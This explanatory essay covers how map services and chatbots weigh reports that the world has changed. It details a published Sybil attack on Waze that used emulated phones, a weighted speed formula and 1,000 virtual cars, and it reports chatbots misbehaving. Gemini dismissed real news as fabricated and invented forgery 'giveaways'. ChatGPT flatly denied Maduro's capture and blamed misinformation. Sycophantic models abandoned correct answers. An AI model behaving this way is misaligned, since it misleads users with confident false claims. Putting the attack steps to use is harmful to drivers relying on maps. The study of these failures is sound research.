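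The decision is harder when the sensor and the reports disagree. Suppose two independent drivers have reported a barrier, which puts the probability that the road is closed at 99.6%, but phones are still moving along it. The operator believes phones move like this on 90% of open roads and only one closed road in 1,000. The sensor data then cuts the probability of a closure to 22%, so with a 50% threshold the road stays in the recommended routes.

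But construction vehicles may make the phones move on one closed road in ten. If so, the same reports and sensor reading give a 97% probability that the road is closed. The system overruled the two drivers because the operator had too much confidence in the sensor. Even with the operator's original figure, a third independent report would have reversed the result.

The Dawid–Skene model offers a partial solution, since an operator can treat the sensor as one more reporter and estimate its accuracy from the data. This works if the sensor is somewhat unreliable everywhere. If it is accurate on thousands of roads and wrong at one building site, its high average accuracy will give it too much weight at that site. The operator would do better to estimate its accuracy separately for roads under construction, or to lower its weight wherever several unconnected people contradict it.

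Official records also need checking. BBC News' *Oxford Low Traffic Neighbourhoods* (2021) reported that dozens of open roads in east Oxford appeared closed on Google Maps and TomTom in June 2021. Oxfordshire County Council said this happened after it submitted data on its new low-traffic neighbourhoods to a Google "network management system". Some streets in these neighbourhoods did have bollards or other barriers. The article describes the cause only as a technical glitch, so the fault may have been in the council's data or in how the software read them.

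An operator who usually finds council data accurate would tend to accept each of these closures. But dozens of entries from one upload aren't independent reports, because a single mistake can produce all of them. Agreement between two apps may also be weak evidence if both got the information from the same source. If phones were moving normally through many of the supposedly closed streets, or a few residents reported that their roads were open, the operator would have good reason to suspect the whole upload.

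### Fake cars and real phones

*Defending against Sybil Devices in Crowdsourced Mapping Services* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2015), presented at a conference in June 2016, is the clearest demonstration of how cheaply someone could fake independent reports. The researchers attacked Waze with software that posed as phones. Security researchers call such fakes Sybil devices.

The researchers first used an emulator, a program that runs a phone's operating system on a computer. They fed it false location data to make Waze show an accident, a hazard or a road closure wherever they liked, and confirmed that this worked at more than 50 places, three times each. A fake event stayed on the map for about 30 minutes. Two "not there" answers in a row would remove it, but a "thanks" between them prevented that, so an attacker could keep the event on the map by sending another fake car past it to answer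 "thanks". Fake accidents and construction sites also appeared on Google Maps about two minutes later, without any further check, so a driver who looked at both apps might have thought that two sources agreed.

Faking a traffic jam was just as easy on an empty road. One virtual car driving slowly was enough. On a highway with a 65 mph limit, Waze showed congestion when the estimated speed fell below 40 mph. When real cars are also on the road, the attacker has to outvote them, so the researchers worked out how Waze combined different speeds. Their best-fitting formula was

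S = (S_major × N_major + S_mean × N_minor) / (N_major + N_minor)

where S_major is the speed of the larger group, N_major and N_minor are the sizes of the two groups, and S_mean is the average speed of all the cars. Suppose three fake cars drive at 20 mph and two real ones at 75. The ordinary average is 42 mph, which wouldn't count as a jam. The formula gives 28.8, which would. Giving the majority extra weight is a sensible way to ignore one parked car, but it helps anyone who can manufacture a majority.

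A majority was also easy to fake. A script registered 1,000 accounts in a day. An ordinary laptop could run only about ten emulators, so the researchers decoded the messages between the app and Waze's servers and wrote a much lighter program that imitated them. One server could then run 1,000 virtual cars using 2% of its processor. The researchers drove these cars along a remote Texas highway at 15 mph for an hour in the middle of the night. Waze showed a traffic jam after five minutes and kept showing it for the rest of the test.

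For ethical reasons, the team chose roads without Waze users and stopped when any came near, so the "real" drivers in the speed tests were also the team's own virtual cars. The experiments show that Waze would accept fake reports, but an attacker on a busy road would have needed many more virtual cars.

One proposed defence was to check whether phones had ever physically met. The server would have one phone broadcast a random string over Wi-Fi and a second phone nearby send it back. A program simulating a phone in Texas can't receive a radio signal there. In tests between two cars at about 65 mph, this worked 98% of the time when the cars were less than 80 metres apart and less than 10% of the time beyond 140 metres.

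Each successful exchange adds a link between two devices. Over months, the links form a network in which real drivers have many connections to each other. Fake devices can link freely among themselves, but they can reach real drivers only through physical phones that the attacker drives around. The server would start from a few trusted places, such as known public Wi-Fi points, and score each device by how likely a short random walk along the links is to reach it. Random walks rarely cross into a cluster of fakes, so the fakes get low scores.

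Wang and colleagues tested this in a simulation with 10,000 real users and 1,000 fakes. If the attacker connected all the fakes through one physical phone, a randomly chosen fake scored lower than a randomly chosen real user more than 98% of the time. The attacker needed at least 500 physical phones to reduce the method to guesswork. That would make an attack much more expensive, but the network was synthetic, and they warned that the figures might differ in real cities. The method could also mistake real users for fakes if they are new, rarely drive, or drive mostly on empty roads, because they meet few other phones.

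The Wi-Fi test also can't show whether a phone is in a car. In February 2020 the German artist Simon Weckert used a cart carrying 99 phones to trick Google Maps into showing a traffic jam. DeCourville recalls the stunt in connection with the A9. The phones were real, and Weckert didn't have to forge their positions. Google's software had treated slow phones as slow cars. The phones could have passed the Wi-Fi test, and counting them as 99 independent drivers would have been the same mistake as counting a copied report twice.

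### What the platforms have disclosed since

Wang and colleagues told Google about their findings before publishing. In April 2016 Waze released a version that sent the user's location only while they were driving, shut itself down after a while in the background, and hid where trips began and ended. The researchers estimated that these changes cut the location data for a typical user by nearly a factor of ten. Waze wrote in its documentation that they were meant to save energy.

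These changes mostly addressed a different problem in the study, that fake devices could follow real Waze users around. They didn't stop anyone from reporting a crash that hadn't happened. The newest app at the time asked new users to verify an account by text message, but the researchers could avoid this by using an older version of the interface or a disposable phone number.

Google says Maps now shows whether an incident report came from its own users or from Waze's, which helps drivers avoid mistaking the same report in both apps for two reports. This label, the account restrictions and the requests for confirmation give outsiders a rough idea of how reports are checked. Without the weights or thresholds, though, outsiders can't work out how many false accounts it would take to close a road today, or whether the 2016 attack would still work.

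### Confirmation and expiry

A true report can become false when conditions change. Suppose two independent reports have made it 99.6% likely that a crash is blocking a road, and that such crashes block the road for an hour on average. If the crash is equally likely to clear in each minute that it remains, the probability that it is still there after t hours is about 0.996 × e^(−t). This probability falls below 50% after 41 minutes and below the 5% threshold after about three hours. An operator who is more worried about missed closures should therefore both accept new alerts more readily and keep old ones longer.

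Real crashes don't clear at a constant rate, but the calculation shows why a crash and a collapsed bridge need different limits. A false report that expires also does less lasting harm than one that later becomes training data.

Google Maps replaces some of this guesswork with evidence by asking drivers, "Is it still there?" Each "yes" extends the alert, and each "no" shortens it. Suppose a driver wrongly answers "no" 2% of the time when the crash is still there and correctly answers "no" 80% of the time when it has gone. Each "no" divides the odds that the crash is still there by 40. If the probability starts at 99.6%, one "no" lowers it to 86%, a second to 14%, and a third to 0.4%. Two would clear the alert at a 50% threshold, which matches the rule that Wang and colleagues found in Waze. At the 5% threshold, the app should wait for a third.

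Sometimes the sender knows a report is false because they pressed the button by accident. Android Authority's *Incident report regrets?* (January 2026) noted that Google Maps users generally couldn't delete an incident report after sending it. Code in a new version of the app suggested that Google was preparing an option for users to delete all their reports, but a live report would only be unlinked from the account immediately and would stay on the map until it expired. Someone who reported a crash by mistake would still have to wait for other drivers to deny it, even though an immediate retraction is among the strongest evidence that a report is false.

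Confirmation and expiry both seem to have failed in October 2026 around Chicago and other Midwestern cities. Accident icons covered almost all the roads in some areas, including roads with no trace of an accident. Fakti.bg reported that some had been active for about 17 hours, and McNeal found user complaints going back a week. The icons appeared on phones and on the web, but the map of Seattle looked normal.

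If a crash lasts about an hour, a report from 17 hours ago is almost no help in judging the road now, because the chance that the road is blocked is back to that of an ordinary day. Plenty of drivers on a busy Chicago road could have answered "no" in that time, and the alerts should have expired even if none had.

Fakti.bg considers a fault on Google's servers the most likely explanation, and doubts that one user sent all the reports, since Google can restrict such accounts. That seems right, because false reports could have put the icons on the map but wouldn't explain why they stayed there. Many of the reports may have been true when drivers sent them, but by the next day nobody looking at the map could tell which icons marked a crash still blocking the road.

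## When does a language model believe a user who says the world has changed?

A chatbot usually has one user in the conversation and has to answer within seconds, so it can't wait for a second report the way a map operator who doubts a driver can. If the user says that a government fell this morning, the language model behind the chatbot can judge the claim only from its training data, the text of the conversation and, in some products, a web search.

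In this section, a model "believes" a report if it answers as though the report were true. It can fail by rejecting a true report that contradicts its training data, or by accepting a false one because the user asserted it. Attempts to stop a model from accepting false reports often make it more likely to reject true ones.

### A true date that looked like a trick

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later ran AI at Tesla, tried Google's Gemini 3 the day before its release on 18 November 2025. The model's training data ended in 2024, and it answered as if the year were 2024. When Karpathy told it that the date was 17 November 2025, it replied that he was trying to trick it, according to BusinessGhana, which republished a TechCrunch story. He showed it news articles, images and search results, but it called them AI-generated fakes and listed the "dead giveaways" in the images.

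Karpathy then realised he had not switched on the model's search tool. Once he turned it on, the model found that his headlines were real, accepted the date and apologised.

Trusting a search more than pasted articles is reasonable, since a user can easily invent an article. The mistake was the starting assumption about the current date. People use a model only after its training has ended, and often for a year or more, so someone using a model whose data end in 2024 is probably doing so in 2025 or later.

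A model that starts out too confident in a wrong answer can still favour it after seeing good evidence. Suppose, using invented figures, that a model starts at 1,000 to 1 in favour of 2024, and that Karpathy's articles were 100 times as likely to appear if the year was 2025. After the model sees the articles, the odds are still 10 to 1 in favour of 2024. If it had started at even odds, the same articles would have made 2025 99% likely.

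The list of giveaways is also worrying because it shows that a language model can produce plausible reasons for a conclusion whether or not the conclusion is right. Karpathy's material was real, so the details the model listed could not have been signs of forgery. On a subject less certain than today's date, such reasons might persuade the user.

A model can also accept the current date and then fail to use it. In *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a user noticed that the model's visible reasoning treated dates in 2025 as far in the future and attributed them to an error in the computer's clock. When the user asked what day it was, the model apologised for its error, then described 3 April 2025 as "only about a year from now".

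### The morning Maduro was captured

Early on 3 January 2026, US forces attacked Caracas and captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. A little before 9 a.m. New York time, WIRED magazine asked several chatbots why the United States had invaded Venezuela and captured Maduro. It used the free versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, along with Perplexity, an AI search service.

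Rzeczpospolita's *ChatGPT zaprzeczał inwazji na Wenezuelę. Sztuczna inteligencja w chaosie* (2026) reports that Claude and Gemini gave up-to-date answers when asked about the US invasion of Venezuela, and that Gemini cited 15 sources. ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen." It then attributed the claim to sensational headlines, misinformation on social media, and people mistaking sanctions for military action, according to the WIRED extract in Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro*. Perplexity answered that credible reporting did not support the question's premise and that Maduro was still president "as of late 2025".

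Claude had a search tool and used it. The training cutoffs do not explain which model got it right, because neither model's training data could have contained an event from that morning. Rzeczpospolita gives the cutoffs as September 2024 for the ChatGPT model and July 2025 for Claude.

WIRED's question presupposed the capture without offering evidence for it, but some users did offer evidence. Levante-EMV's *La IA falla con Venezuela* (2026) describes forum posts by people who said chatbots had dismissed their screenshots of the news as fakes or rumours. ChatGPT kept denying the capture for much of the day, although by the next day the chatbots seemed to accept what had happened. The article doesn't reproduce the conversations, so readers can't judge how good the screenshots were.

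Some of the circulating pictures of Nicolás Maduro's capture were fake. EBU Spotlight's *Photos of Nicolás Maduro's capture by U.S. forces are AI-generated* examined viral images that appeared to show armed guards escorting him across an airfield. A watermark detector confirmed that Google's AI tools had produced some of them. The US government had confirmed the capture but not released an official image of him in custody.

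A chatbot could therefore have been right that a user's photo was fake and still have been wrong about the event. People forge pictures of real events as well as invented ones, so a fake photo should barely change the probability that the event happened, and it doesn't justify telling the user that Maduro is still in power.

### Why a chatbot with a search tool may not use it

WIRED called the wrong answers "expected behavior", given the models' training cutoffs. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University disagreed. It put the same question to ChatGPT on 5 January, and this time ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly (*AI Chatbots Can Search the Web*, Columbia Journalism Review, 2026). OpenAI was unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the Tow Center concluded that the errors came from inconsistent decisions about when to search.

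Searching takes time and computing power, so chatbots don't search for every question. An automated routing system decides from a question's wording and context whether to search, and the companies don't disclose how. Perplexity's spokesman told WIRED that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud". The Tow Center explains that such a flag can lead the system to spend less computing power on a question, and the chatbot may then answer from old data.

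A single repeat two days later shows that the cutoff was not the whole problem, but it can't show what else was involved. OpenAI might have changed its routing over the weekend, or heavy news coverage might have made a search more likely. In an article updated on 5 January, Republic World (2026) put the same questions about Maduro to ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and xAI's Grok. Most of them answered accurately, but still not all.

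The system may also decide whether to search by using the same knowledge that a search would update. A report of a surprising change would then look like a false premise that doesn't need a search, so the system would be least likely to search after the biggest changes. Outsiders can't confirm that this happened with Maduro, but it would explain why ChatGPT corrected the user without checking.

Comparing the expected harm of each choice, as with road closures, suggests a better policy. If a wrong denial is 1,000 times as bad as a search, the system should search whenever the report has more than a one in 1,000 chance of being true. When a user contradicts the model on something that could have changed, the model has a reason to search, even if the claim sounds very unlikely.

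Suspicion does protect users in other cases. NPR and NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, wrote queries based on false stories spread by China, Russia and Iran. Huo (2026) reported in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* that popular chatbots mostly debunked the stories and were less likely than search engines to pass them on uncritically. The AI summaries above search results did worse. A question built on one of those stories can look much like WIRED's question about Maduro. Both state something startling as established fact, so a system can't tell from the wording alone which premise is true.

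### Stating the date and reasoning from it

Even after a search, a model may treat the results as part of a fictional scenario. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* (jefftk, 2026), a blog post by Jeff Kaufman, describes an example from February 2026. Kaufman asked Gemini 3.0 Pro who led the US Department of War, and it correctly named Pete Hegseth. Its reasoning, though, treated 2026 news items about a second Trump term as sounding like satire or an alternate reality.

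When a user asked a language model which models were at the frontier, it described GPT-5.2 and Grok 4, both real products, as speculative. For another question, the model's instructions stated the current date, and the model treated this as further evidence that someone was testing it with an invented scenario.

Kaufman found that Gemini nearly always reached a reasonable answer, so its suspicion mainly wasted time and computing. His examples are a handful of queries by one user. A reader commenting on *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* guessed that the suspicion might be a side effect of training the model to resist prompt injection, in which someone plants text to take control of a model. This is plausible, since such attacks often depend on getting a model to accept something strange about its situation.

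One possible reason for the gap between what a model states and how it reasons comes from van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* They measured a model's current year in two ways. The first was simply to ask for it. The second used verb tense. After "In 1960 there", a model will probably continue with "was", and after "In 2060 there", with "will". The year implied by the model's grammar is the first year y for which

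p_y(past) < p_y(future)

where p_y is the probability of each kind of verb after that year, and present-tense verbs count as future.

In 13 models not yet trained to follow instructions, the implied year was on average within 0.85 years of the cutoff. To try to change the implied year, the researchers trained a small model, OLMo2-1B, to use a year given in its system prompt (the developer's instructions, which come before the conversation). They then tested it with every year from 1900 to 2250. When asked what year it was, the model answered correctly 94.6% of the time, but the year implied by its verbs matched the year it was given only 1.7% of the time and always fell between 2019 and 2030.

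Larger models did not reliably close the gap between the year a model states and the year its verbs imply. With a year in the system prompt, Qwen3.5-27B stated it correctly every time, but its verbs matched it for only 53.3% of the target years. This was the best result in a comparison of models from three families. Directly editing the weights could change either the stated year or the implied one, but no single edit changed both.

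Most of these target years were decades or centuries away, but a chatbot usually has to adjust by only a year or two. Van Adrichem and colleagues also did not test whether a model whose verb tenses imply that it is 2024 is more likely to reject news from 2026. Their findings match what happened in the Gemini 2.5 thread, where the model corrected the date and then miscounted from it, but they did not test Gemini.

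Google Cloud's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* warns that the model may fall back on its training data when a prompt contradicts real-world facts, for example when the prompt says that crabs are fictional. Google suggests that developers tell the model to treat the supplied text as the only source of truth. This would make the model accept true reports of change, but also false claims like the one about crabs.

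A more limited instruction gives the model the current year and its own cutoff. Tabbit reproduces templates that Google suggests for Gemini 3 Flash, one of which gives the year as 2026 and another the model's knowledge cutoff as January 2025. A model given both can work out how much time has passed since its cutoff, and it doesn't have to accept anything else the user says.

### When the user is wrong

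The opposite failure is factual sycophancy, in which a model abandons a correct answer because a user makes a false claim. Researchers often attribute this to training on people's ratings, which can reward agreement. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* that this explanation overemphasizes pleasing the user. In their view, models revise their answers in response to all sorts of information in a conversation, and sycophancy occurs when they give a user's unsupported assertion too much weight.

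The researchers tested two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra, and two Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5. They took multiple-choice questions that each model had already answered correctly and added a claim supporting one of the wrong answers. To make the claim tempting, they chose the wrong answer that another language model rated most plausible. The claim appeared either with the question or as a challenge after the model had answered.

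The researchers kept the claim the same and changed who made it. Models changed their answers to match a user's belief more often than the same belief attributed to a neutral third party. They did so much more often for an expert, a reference work or a lookup tool than for the user. When the user and a credible source supported different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually chose the source's answer. They were also more likely to adopt a claim if the prompt gave its source a better record, using a line such as "This source has been correct on 90% of previous questions".

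Giving more weight to a source that is usually right is sensible, but in these tests the source's record was only a sentence in the prompt. A map operator can calculate a driver's record from past reports, while a model in a single conversation often has only the user's word, so someone who wants it to accept a false claim can describe the source as excellent. Most of the models were nearly as likely to change their answer when a user reported a tool's result as when the result came directly from the tool.

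This seems to conflict with Karpathy's experience of Gemini 3 rejecting real articles he supplied. But Gemini was not among the four models tested, and the test questions did not require the models to accept that it was a year later than they assumed. A claim that contradicts one stored fact may be easier for a model to accept than one that contradicts its assumption about the current date.

Shapira and colleagues told models in one condition that the user would see their answer, and in another that only an independent grader would. The user's false claim had about the same effect in both. If the models were mainly trying to please the user, they should have agreed less in the second condition. The result counts against the idea that models agree only to win approval at that moment, though training for approval could still have created a habit that persists when the user won't see the answer.

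Opus 5 seemed far more resistant to users' suggestions than Sonnet 5. It adopted the suggested answer 21% of the time, against 78% for Sonnet. When the suggestion came from a credible source, the figures were 27% and 98%. For half of the questions in this comparison, the model had started with a wrong answer and the suggestion was correct, so Sonnet's 78% includes correct suggestions it accepted as well as false ones.

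Opus was harder to persuade than Sonnet, but it was not clearly better at deciding whom to trust. When the claim was attributed to a credible source instead of the user, Sonnet adopted it 20 percentage points more often, and Opus only 6. Someone who chooses a model solely for its low sycophancy score might get one that ignores an expert's correction about three times in four.

Shapira and colleagues tried to reduce sycophancy with system prompts that warned the models only about deferring to the user. The prompts also made the models less willing to accept claims from reliable sources. Across the frontier models, how much less they deferred to the user was closely correlated with how much less they accepted reliable claims (0.87, where 1 would be a perfect correlation).

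### Removing the weights behind sycophancy

A correlation can't show whether both behaviours depend on the same parts of a model, so the researchers tested this in two smaller models with public weights, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They collected 512 examples of each model giving in to a user and estimated how much removing each weight would suppress those responses.

Let ℓ be the model's loss on a sycophantic response, a number that rises as the model becomes less likely to produce it. Setting a weight w to zero changes the loss by approximately

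−w × ∂ℓ/∂w

where ∂ℓ/∂w is how quickly the loss rises as the weight increases. A large positive result means that removing the weight should make the sycophantic response less likely. The researchers averaged this figure over all the examples, set aside weights that seemed important for ordinary questions and instructions, and changed the 1,000 highest-scoring remaining weights to zero. That was about one in ten million of the weights they could have chosen.

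The edited models gave in to users less often, including on new questions and under new kinds of pressure. Their scores on reading, factual knowledge and programming stayed close to those of the original models. But they also became less likely to accept information from credible sources, even when it would have corrected a wrong answer. None of the examples used to choose the weights included such sources.

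Shapira and colleagues then repeated the selection using only examples in which the model followed a reliable source. About a third of the 1,000 weights were the same as in the sycophancy selection. When they reran the sycophancy selection with different samples, 70–85% of the weights matched, so a third is a substantial but far from complete overlap. Sycophancy and following a reliable source depend partly on the same weights, at least in these small models, but they may use enough different weights for better training to separate them.

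### Pressure and evidence

A model should respond differently to "Are you sure?" and to a reference that answers the question. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) measured the two responses separately in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*. They call it unsupported yielding when a model abandons a right answer because a user disagrees without giving new information, and rational updating when a model corrects a wrong answer after receiving relevant evidence.

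Let y* be the correct answer to question x, ŷ0 the model's first answer and ŷ1 its answer after a second message. That message is either pressure, f_p, or evidence, f_e. The questions that matter for unsupported yielding are those the model first got right:

D_UY = {x : ŷ0(x) = y*}

S_UY = {x in D_UY : ŷ1(x; f_p) ≠ y*}

R_UY = |S_UY| / |D_UY|

Here, S_UY contains the right answers that the model gave up, the vertical bars mean the number of questions in a set, and R_UY is the rate of unsupported yielding. For rational updating, the questions are those it first got wrong:

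D_RU = {x : ŷ0(x) ≠ y*}

S_RU = {x in D_RU : ŷ1(x; f_e) = y*}

R_RU = |S_RU| / |D_RU|

If a model gets 100 questions right and gives up 30 of those answers under pressure, R_UY is 30%. If it gets another 50 wrong and corrects 30 of them after reading the evidence, R_RU is 60%. An ideal model has a low R_UY and a high R_RU.

Ma and colleagues tested four small open-weight models on questions about common misconceptions, facts about people and things, claims to verify, and mathematics. The pressure message suggested a wrong answer and asked whether the model was sure. The evidence came either as a reference note or as the same text introduced with "I think". The table gives each model's average before any further training.

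| Model | Gives up a right answer under pressure | Corrects a wrong answer after a reference note | Corrects it when the user presents the same text as a belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.5% | 60.7% | 53.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 73.6% | 64.1% | 55.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 49.9% | 59.8% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.1% | 53.7% | 40.0% |

Presenting evidence as the user's own view lowered the correction rate by about 7 to 15 percentage points. As a result, the two Llama models corrected only about 55% of their wrong answers when a user supplied the evidence, even though they gave up more than 70% of their right answers when a user objected without any.

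The size of this penalty depended heavily on the type of question. When the user presented the evidence, Qwen's correction rate fell from 81.2% to 45.6% on claims to verify, but all four models did slightly better on common misconceptions. The wording may matter as much as the source, because "I think" can express doubt as well as identify the speaker. A user with a document should probably name and quote it rather than present it as a personal opinion.

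The researchers then trained the models on pairs of answers, one marked as better than the other. Some pairs taught a model to keep a right answer under pressure, and others taught it to accept evidence. Training Llama-3.1 only to resist pressure cut its unsupported yielding on claims to verify by 32.9 percentage points, but its rational updating on the same kind of question fell by 53.7 points when the evidence came in a reference note and by 48.9 when it came from the user. Training it only to accept evidence on the mathematics questions raised rational updating by 15 points but also raised unsupported yielding by 11.7.

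Training on both kinds of example helped but did not solve the problem. Out of four sets of questions, the two abilities failed to improve together on one set for Llama-3.1, one for Gemma, two for Llama-3.2, and three for Qwen, which already resisted pressure well.

The trade-off is common but not inevitable. For facts about people and things, such as someone's occupation, joint training reduced yielding and increased updating in three of the four models. These facts most resemble the ones a user might report as changed. Llama-3.1 yielded 46.9 points less often and updated 13.5 points more often when it received a reference note.

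### Facts that no longer hold

Both studies mostly use questions with settled answers, such as who composed a violin concerto. If a model knows the answer to such a question and a user disagrees, the user is usually wrong. But when a fact can change, an answer that was right when the model learned it may be wrong today.

Suppose that a country changes its leader once every five years on average, at a steady rate. Eighteen months after a model's cutoff, the probability that someone else is in office is

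1 − e^(−1.5/5) = 26%

Now suppose a user says that the leader has changed, without offering any evidence, and that users are 20 times as likely to say this when it is true as when it is false. The probability of a change rises from 26% to 87%. If the same user disputes a settled fact that the model has only a 1% chance of getting wrong, a likelihood ratio of 20 raises that chance to just 17%. (As before, the figures are only for illustration.)

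The model should therefore lean towards the user who reports a change of leader and keep its answer about the concerto, although both users offered the same amount of evidence. A model trained to resist every unsupported claim equally would handle the concerto well but the change of leader badly. To tell the cases apart, a model needs to estimate how often each kind of fact changes and how long ago its training data ended.

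The model also has to judge each part of a report separately. Foreign troops capture a president far less often than a country changes presidents, so on 3 January it would have been reasonable to require strong evidence that Maduro had been captured. But ChatGPT also told users that he was still in power, which training data that ended 15 months earlier could not establish.

The two measures used by Ma and colleagues leave out the most common kind of report about a changed fact, in which a user corrects an outdated answer without giving evidence. For example, a model might say that Lionel Messi still plays in Paris, and the user might reply that he has moved to Miami. Unsupported yielding applies only when the model's first answer is right, and rational updating applies only when the user gives evidence. One of Shapira and colleagues' experiments includes users who correct a wrong answer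 without evidence, but again on settled questions.

The Maduro tests did use a fact that had changed after the cutoff. However, WIRED asked one question about one event and didn't give any chatbot an equally surprising report that was false, so a system that accepted everything it was told would have scored perfectly.

A better test would pair each real change from after the cutoff with an invented one of the same kind, such as a minister's actual resignation with a made-up one. A user would report both in the same words. With search, a good model should accept the true report and reject the false one. Without search, it can't tell them apart and should treat both as uncertain. If it accepted the real resignation and confidently denied the invented one there, it would be guessing, even if it scored well.

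Shapira and colleagues similarly argue that whether a model was right to change any answer depends on the support it had at the time, since good evidence can point to a wrong answer and an unsupported claim can turn out to be true.

### Answering a report that the model can't check

When the model has no search tool, or the event is too recent or too local to have reached the web, it should tell the user what its training data showed, when that data ended, and that it can't confirm the change. On the morning of Maduro's capture, a good answer without search would have been something like: "My information ends in September 2024, when Maduro was president. That may have changed, and I can't check. A current news site will have the latest."

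This answer doesn't try to explain how the user was supposedly misled, which was the most harmful part of what ChatGPT and Perplexity wrote. Neither chatbot had evidence of confusion or misinformation. The Tow Center worries that such confident denials could persuade people who have read accurate news that someone has manipulated them.

The model can usually still help with the task. If a user wants a letter addressed to a new minister, it can write the letter with the name the user gave and add that it hasn't verified the appointment. If the report is wrong, the user can correct the letter before sending it. Waze similarly reroutes a driver who reports a closure before it shows the closure to anyone else.

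For riskier requests, the answer should depend on whether wrongly believing the user or wrongly doubting them would do more harm. Suppose a user says a regulator has just warned against a medicine. The model can advise them to check with a pharmacist before taking the next dose, even if it finds no other sign of a warning. If the user says the regulator has withdrawn a warning, the model should keep mentioning the warning until someone can confirm the withdrawal. Both claims may be equally likely, but wrongly believing the second could hurt somebody.

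A model also has to make its doubt easy to understand. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) tested seven models in five languages with requests that contained a false statement and asked for study material or academic papers. The models pushed back in 65.3% of answers. But 29.4% of all answers mixed pushback with praise or agreement, and many of these put the agreement first. A study with 300 people suggested that such answers may fail to correct a false belief.

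Those statements were false, so the right response was to say so. When a model can't check a report, it shouldn't call the report false, but it can be just as direct about what it can't confirm. "You raise an important point, although the situation is complex" doesn't make clear whether the model has accepted the report. "I can't confirm that the minister has resigned" is clear, and the model can then continue with the letter.

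A user's claim that the world has changed is enough evidence for a draft that the same user will read before sending. Keeping the claim after the conversation ends requires much stronger evidence, because it could then affect answers to other people.

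## How does an accepted report change later behaviour?

Suppose a user tells a city's health chatbot that the clinic on Elm Street has moved to Oak Road, and city staff confirm the move by phoning the clinic. The next person to ask will still get the old address unless the city keeps the correction somewhere that affects the chatbot's answers. The correction could stay in the conversation, or it could go into a record that the system retrieves, a memory store of corrections, or the model's weights.

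### Four places for one correction

A language model works from the text of the whole conversation each time it replies, up to a length limit. If a user types a new address, the model can use it for directions later in the same chat, but not after the conversation ends.

The city may also keep a directory of clinics for the chatbot to search. If staff update the address there, everyone who asks afterwards can get the new one, unless the search finds the old address elsewhere, such as in a 2024 leaflet.

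A memory store keeps the correction as a separate entry, such as "The Elm Street clinic moved to 12 Oak Road in September 2026". This is useful when the city can't find the source of the error, or when the old address came from the model's training and there is no record to edit. The system has to retrieve the entry when it is relevant, and the model has to use it instead of what it learned in training.

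Changing the model's weights removes the need to retrieve the correction later, but it is the hardest kind of change to inspect or reverse, because no single weight stores a fact such as a clinic's address.

| Where the correction is kept | How it works | Who is affected | How soon | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | The model reads the user's message before replying | One user | Next reply | Correct it in the chat, or start a new one |
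| Retrieved record | Staff change the record, and a search supplies it to the model | Everyone whose question leads to that record | Once the search uses the new version | Restore the old version |
| Memory store | A search adds the stored correction to the model's input | One user, a group or everyone, depending on who can read the entry | Once the system has saved the entry | Delete the entry or mark it invalid |
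| Weights | Training or direct editing changes the model's parameters | Everyone who uses that version of the model | After editing or training, testing and release | Restore earlier weights, or remove the added ones |

### Teaching a model without retraining it

*Towards Teachable Reasoning Systems* (Dalvi Mishra, Tafjord and Clark, 2022) described TeachMe, a question-answering system with fixed weights and a memory of users' corrections. TeachMe gave a short chain of reasons with each answer so that the user could see which reason was wrong. In one exchange, it answered that a magnet can attract a penny. The user replied that a penny is made of copper. TeachMe tried again, stating that magnets attract copper, and the user marked that as false. TeachMe stored both corrections in memory and then correctly answered a question about a copper pan.

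For each new question, TeachMe searched its memory for up to five sentences that shared words with the question. It gave these sentences to the model and also had the model generate an explanation starting with each one. It then took its answer from the explanation with the highest score.

The researchers tested this with eight users from their own organisation. They chose 31 science questions that depended on five facts and that TeachMe often got wrong. Each user corrected TeachMe on five questions, one for each fact, which took 19 minutes on average. TeachMe's accuracy on the other 26 questions, which the users had not seen, then rose from 38% to 55%.

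Across all eight users, 41 of the 208 hidden answers changed from wrong to right and seven from right to wrong. The researchers checked some of the improved answers and found that about a fifth had bad reasoning and were right by luck. The hidden questions relied on the same five facts as the taught ones, so the result shows that a correction can help with related questions, but not that it improves the system in general.

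In a larger test with simulated corrections, accuracy on 500 questions rose from 72.6% to 77.0%. The researchers examined 50 of the cases where teaching had not helped, and in 27 of them the right fact was in memory but the search had failed to find it.

A true entry can still cause a mistake if the system retrieves it for the wrong question. TeachMe had correctly chosen salmon over penguins as the animal that uses gills to breathe in water, but it switched to penguins after retrieving a user's fact about animals navigating by magnetic patterns.

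In the penny example, the user's correction was reasonable for some coins and wrong for others. British pennies made since 1992 have a steel core, so a magnet does attract them. TeachMe stored the correction as a plain sentence with no country or date. Dalvi Mishra and colleagues listed conflicting facts and users with different contexts in mind among the unsolved problems.

### Agents that learn after each task

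More recent systems apply the same idea to agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. In *Learning on the Job* (July 2026), Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem tested a shared memory called Spark on 97 simulated banking tasks. In each task, an agent talked to a simulated customer, searched about 700 policy documents and changed records in a database. All three work for The Memory Company, which makes Spark.

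The study compared three conditions. The baseline agent could search the documents but kept no memory between attempts. In the "experience" condition, the agent was told only whether it had succeeded after each attempt, and it wrote a lesson to its memory. In the "instruction" condition, it also received the correct sequence of actions after a failure. Each agent tried every task four times.

| Model | No memory | Told only success or failure | Also given the correct actions |
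|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 6.4% | 10.3% | 17.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.8% | Not tested | 39.7% |

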